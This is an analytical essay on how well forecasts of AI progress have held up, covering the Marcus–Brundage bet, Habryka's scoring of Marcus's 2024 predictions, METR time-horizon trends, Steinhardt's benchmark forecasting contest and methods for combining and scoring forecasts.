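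Marcus found an opponent on 30 December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet on ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and kept the other four tasks from the offer to Musk.

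A panel of judges will decide, and a task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, defined as around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges are not supposed to fail a task simply because nobody has built a system for it. Several systems may share the tasks, but not ten entirely separate ones. Marcus and Brundage also softened the last task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI would have to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all successfully, and the papers would rely only on results in or close to existing formal libraries.

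The labels in the table are estimates, since the judges won't rule until after the deadline. "Open" marks tasks that depend on a judge's taste or allow no made-up content.

| Task | In the 2022 offer? | Evidence at December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, summarise it accurately and explain its characters' motives | Yes | One invented event would spoil the summary | Open |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | Yes | Models of 2025 handled most altered stories about beliefs, but missed some simple ones | Partial |
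| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | No | Strong models still guess at facts they don't know | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | No | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, though its games are small | Strong |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | One invented case is enough to fail | Open |
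| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Yes | AI has written far longer proofs in Lean, but a checker catches their errors, and ordinary software has nothing equivalent | Partial |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | No | Depends on taste | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | No | Depends on taste | Open |
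| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help | No | Navier–Stokes and other proofs, if mathematics counts as science | Partial |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October papers, and for the Riemann hypothesis | Strong |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Only there | Robots are far behind | Not met |

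On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This was defensible then if "solved" meant passing a strict test. Within a week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and the Lean proofs followed in October and November. By December, his claim was hard to defend for the proof task and doubtful for the game task. A strict judge could still object that converting a model's own proofs isn't the same as converting 20 papers written by people.

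Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, so if it fails both of the artistic ones, it has to succeed at everything else. The rules for the film summary, the obituaries and the legal briefs all forbid inventing things, and failing those three would be enough to lose him the bet. His chances therefore depend heavily on hallucination, the weakness Marcus has predicted most consistently. Unlike the models in Artificial Analysis's test, a system writing a brief or an obituary could look up its sources, which should make those two tasks easier.

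The stakes are better evidence of Brundage's beliefs than of Marcus's. Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needed a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus needed only a 9% chance, so accepting these terms doesn't show that he was confident. Brundage and Marcus added a note making a similar point. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance at 83%.

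The same forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. If they meant the five tasks in the bet Marcus offered Musk in 2022, which Musk never accepted, they expected Musk's side to win. The two lists of tasks are similar, but doing three out of five by 2029 is much easier than doing eight out of ten by 2027. A prediction that AI won't pass Marcus's tests therefore means little without a number of tests and a deadline.

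The day after he announced the bet, Marcus made a more cautious forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. That forecast came true, and the strongest evidence in the table all dates from 2026.

### Seven out of seven

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for that year. At the end of the year, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December but not yet released. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described 2024.

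| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | The opposite | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Little pressure to cut prices | 1 |
| Very little "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors | Leading companies are secure | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 |
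| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest ever | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits | 0.1 |

The scores add up to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka said 4 would also be reasonable, and perhaps 5 at a stretch. On the first prediction, he counted more than 20 models from more than ten companies, using a list by the research group Epoch AI. On adoption, he argued that every company was trying to use AI and that he could hardly imagine a faster spread. He thought that if this counted as "modest", nothing could have proved the prediction wrong.

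Marcus called the critique uncharitable and objected most to the second score, because he had named GPT-5 as the yardstick when almost everyone expected it soon, and it didn't appear. He is right about this, as the prediction market's 76% shows that he was going against the common view. Habryka replied that reasoning models were a massive advance whatever OpenAI called them, which is also right. Marcus had put two claims into one line, and only the one in brackets came true.

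They also disagreed about what adoption and profit meant. Marcus said that trying a product isn't adopting it. Habryka counted the profits of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Marcus left hardware companies out of his own review of the year. Neither reading is unreasonable, and the original post was too short to show which one Marcus meant. Giving him full credit for GPT-5 alone would make his score 4.25.

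Inverting a prediction is a good way to test whether it rules anything out, but it doesn't measure how surprising the prediction was. Habryka gave Marcus the same full mark for price wars and for hallucinations, without asking how many people had expected either. A fairer method would compare Marcus's probability with everyone else's. Suppose he had been 90% sure that there would be no GPT-5 in 2024, when the market probability was 24%. His probability would have been 3.75 times the market's, so he would have scored about 1.9 bits more than the market under the standard logarithmic rule. On a prediction that everyone already thought 95% likely, even complete certainty would have gained him only 0.07 bits. Marcus gave no probabilities for the seven predictions, so nobody can do this calculation properly.

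In the same review, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He also conceded that he had overstated his prediction that people would see 2024 as the year of disillusionment with AI, and that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he feared.

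### Grading 2,218 claims

In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, programmer Dave Goldblatt reports using AI models to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT separately graded the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and Goldblatt combined the results. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence could settle the matter, and that Marcus's specific technical claims were the most accurate.

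In an online discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, Goldblatt said that Claude had graded 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41% of the 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. He added that the evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus had made more of these claims as the contradictions accumulated.

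These figures are weak evidence, for reasons Goldblatt mostly accepts. Claude recorded a verdict for each claim but no sources or reasoning. When a reader asked why it had marked a claim about driver-assistance systems as supported, Goldblatt could only point to evidence outside the dataset. He has no good answer to the objection that AI models are grading claims about AI models. No person checked the verdicts, though he published the data so that others could.

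The choice of claims is a bigger problem than the grading. Another reader found that many of the supported claims were obvious or matters of opinion, such as the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Marcus also repeats himself, so 120 claims about hallucination aren't 120 separate predictions. A correct prediction repeated in 50 posts counts 50 times, and a wrong one made only once hardly affects the total. Goldblatt himself called the overall accuracy "a distraction".

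The verdict on the bubble claims depends heavily on when they are graded. In March 2026 there had been no crash, so Claude could mark a warning of one as contradicted. On 5 November Marcus wrote that the AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the fall in the markets at $2.5 trillion. A warning with no date can't be proved wrong in March, because a crash could still come later. For the same reason, its author deserves little credit if one comes in November.

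## How forecasts from trends did over the same years

A forecast from a trend usually gives a date and a number, so it can be scored, unlike a warning with no date. The four verdicts suit claims that a machine cannot do something, but for these forecasts a reader can check how far off they were and in which direction. The best-documented forecasts since 2021 mostly predicted too little progress.

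### What a scaling law predicts

The steadiest trend in the field is the scaling law that Kaplan's team described in 2020. It holds that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.05. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a developer can extend it from a few small models to predict the loss of a much larger one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Bowman reproduces the graph, which covers a ten-billion-fold range of computation. With Kaplan's exponent, an increase of that size would cut loss by about two-thirds.

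The law doesn't predict what the larger model will be able to do. Bowman describes how scores on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of 202 language tasks, rose with scale overall, but on individual tasks could rise gradually, jump, stay level, fall or go up and down. He compares training a bigger model to buying a "mystery box". OpenAI apparently found out only after training GPT-3 that it could learn a new task from a few examples. People noticed only several months after its wide release that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

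Some of the jumps may come from the way researchers score tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If scaling raises its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its score on whole problems goes from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a jump in the final scores.

Forecasters who wanted to predict skills therefore had to extend the test scores themselves.

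### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants estimated the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two used images and video. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool that rewarded accurate probabilities.

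Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

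The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The contestants did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they predicted even that much. The actual results on both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tail of their probability distributions. Bowman adds that the 2022 results were well above the consensus forecast for 2024.

The error on MATH looks worse because Google happened to publish the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had published it a day later, the contestants would have looked accurate in 2022 and inaccurate in 2023.

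A better-paid group did no better than the contestants, though the contestants may also have been careless. Steinhardt gave Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Google went on to reach in 2022. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

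One commenter on Steinhardt's review offered a good explanation. By 2021 researchers had tried very few models on MATH, so there was hardly a trend to extend. Scores on new tests sometimes rise very fast at first. On LAMBADA, an older test, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. With so few earlier results, the forecasters should have given much wider ranges.

The forecasts were more accurate at the second attempt, at least on some platforms. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH score had risen to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were near the middle of what he expected. He had looked at the overall trend and also estimated how much each possible source of improvement, such as larger models or more training on mathematical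 text, would add.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. The Hypermind contestants again put almost no probability on the actual MMLU result. Steinhardt also looked at a separate 2022 tournament, in which AI experts did better than "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions. In the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, but it passed 55% within a year.

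By 2025 the typical forecast had improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the scores at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

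### METR's time horizons

Scores on a test can't go above 100%, so a trend in them has to flatten eventually. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure without that ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software, from picking out a file by its name to work that takes many hours. They had skilled people attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

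p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, which Kwa and colleagues call the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, however long the model takes, and the 50% success rate is an average across those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

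GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled roughly every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

The horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take people about a working week. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about 8 hours.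 Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, if a working week is 40 hours, models would reach the one-month mark around the middle of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

Even people close to the data were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reward training took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, so there was no sign of that slowdown by November, though the forecast also covers 2027.

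### Alexander's image bet

Alexander's 2022 bet with Vitor was a looser kind of trend forecast, because he had no measured series to extend, only his general observation that models' faults disappear in later versions. At the time, the image generator DALL-E 2 tended to draw the right objects but combine them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that it lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving the problem would be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

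Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would make ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

| Date | Generator | Prompts it got right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The best then available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
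| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander's own count) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander was right about the outcome but much too optimistic about the timing. He expected the problems to go away with "a few months of future research". In September 2022 he announced that he had already won, but professional evaluators judged that the images satisfied only one of the five prompts.

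The terms were lenient enough that a generator that drew a scene correctly only once in 15 attempts would have had about an even chance of passing that prompt. ChatGPT got every scene right on the first try, so it didn't need the extra attempts.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but disputed that AI had mastered building wholes out of parts. He has a point, since Alexander reported that the same model failed on a longer prompt asking for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Still, Vitor had accepted the five prompts as a test of his theory, and the theory did badly on them.

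### Promises and extrapolations

The best-known bad forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and American programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

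Hinton had good evidence that networks were improving quickly at recognising images. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and he had no measurements of progress on any of that.

Musk had even less evidence when he wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. He named no test and no data series, and he had founded an AI company the year before. At the end of 2025, no single system could do more than four of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

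A forecast should count as an extrapolation only if it names a measured series, gives the rate at which the series has been changing and derives the date from the two. Kwa and colleagues did this, but Hinton and Musk did not. If we count executives' promises as trend forecasts, trends seem to lead people to expect too much, but the past five years' forecasts from measured trends were mostly too low.

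Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" model, which estimated when developers could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, was only partly a forecast from trends. She based the amount of computation required on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, or the amount evolution used to produce brains. She then estimated the date by extending trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training methods. Her middle estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

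A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as describing the changes largely as "updates made from thinking about things more". The reader also suggests that social pressure may have influenced the first estimate. It is too early to check either date, but the forecast moved by ten years in the space of two, which shows how sensitive such a model is to its assumptions. For example, if developers need a thousand times as much effective computation as they have, they need about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and five years at two.

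### Where trends mislead

Kwa and colleagues had several series to choose from, and the forecast depended heavily on the choice. The table starts each series at a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and extends it to 20 November 2026.

| Series | Doubling time | Horizon it implies |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, all models since 2019 | 207 days | about 8 hours |
| METR's tasks, models from 2024 only | 143 days | about 19 hours |
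| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems | about 70 days | about 420 hours |

By then the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week, so the middle series came closest, though a forecaster in March 2025 couldn't have been sure that it would. Forecasters still have to choose between trends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 but 196 days for the whole period.

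Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures. On those three, two separate trend lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A forecaster extending the older line in early 2024 would have had no data from which to estimate the newer one.

Within a series, the slope is more reliable than any single point. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using various assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

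Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. Fithian (2026) gives some support to this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that part of the early growth in horizons required less improvement than it appeared to.

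By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that long. The November update added longer ones, but Faisal reports that the times humans need for the new set are mostly estimates. So the most recent part of the trend, which matters most for extending it, rests on weaker data than the rest.

Inferring useful work from a test score is the most uncertain step. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how well its agents did on the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed about three-quarters of the complex programming tasks that involved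 running trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data of this kind from OpenAI and Google with the METR trend. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Horizons from the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, were more than 100 times as long as the real-world ones.

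Part of that gap may come from whose time the researchers count. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on people who are new to the task. If OpenAI and Google timed their tasks by what experienced staff would need, the difference could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026, and a constant difference in how tasks are timed can't explain slower growth.

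Other tests of real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two of the six lead its index of benchmark scores. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier.

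### Combining a theory with a trend

A theory can help decide where a trend applies. Developers can reward a model for correct answers only if they have a way to check them, which probably explains why models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics. The theory doesn't predict when models will gain an ability, but it is a good reason not to assume that they will improve at choosing research topics as quickly as they have at programming.

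Often, though, theory and trend lead to different answers to the same question, and a forecaster needs one probability. Suppose, as an invented example, the question is whether any model will pass a certain test within two years. A theorist who thinks the method can't work says 5%, and someone who extrapolates from past scores says 60%.

A common way to combine them is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. The natural logarithms of these are −2.94 and 0.41. If the theory gets a weight w, the combined log-odds are

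w × (−2.94) + (1 − w) × 0.41

With equal weights the result is −1.27, a probability of about 22%. A plain average of the two percentages would be 32.5%. The log-odds method comes out lower because it gives more influence to confident forecasts. In log-odds, the difference between 5% and 1% is about as large as the difference between 50% and 16%.

The Brier score measures how good such a probability was. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

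| Forecast | Probability | Score if a model passes | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Theory weighted 0.8 | 9.3% | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Theory weighted 0.5 | 21.9% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Theory weighted 0.2 | 43.4% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Trend alone | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The benefit of combining the theory with the trend appears over many questions, since on any single question one of the two alone gets the best score. Suppose models pass a quarter of the tests about which the two disagree in this way. The theorist then averages 0.23, the trend forecaster 0.31 and the equal mixture 0.19. The equal mixture beats both whenever the share of passes is between about 13% and 41%. If models pass more often than that, the trend alone scores better.

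The right weight therefore depends on how often events of this kind have happened before, which a forecaster can estimate only from a record of past questions. Without that record, equal weights are a reasonable start. In 1989 the statistician Robert Clemen reviewed two decades of research on combining forecasts and found that combinations were usually more accurate than individual forecasts, and that simple averages often did as well as more complicated methods.

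In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics since the 1980s. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who explained most things by one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. A linguist or psychologist who derives a permanent limit on AI from a single theory is making that kind of forecast.

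Tetlock also found no area in which the experts clearly beat simple extrapolation. This result favors forecasting from trends, but his questions were mostly about subjects such as elections and economic growth, where next year often resembles this one. AI test scores can change much faster. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in less than a year.
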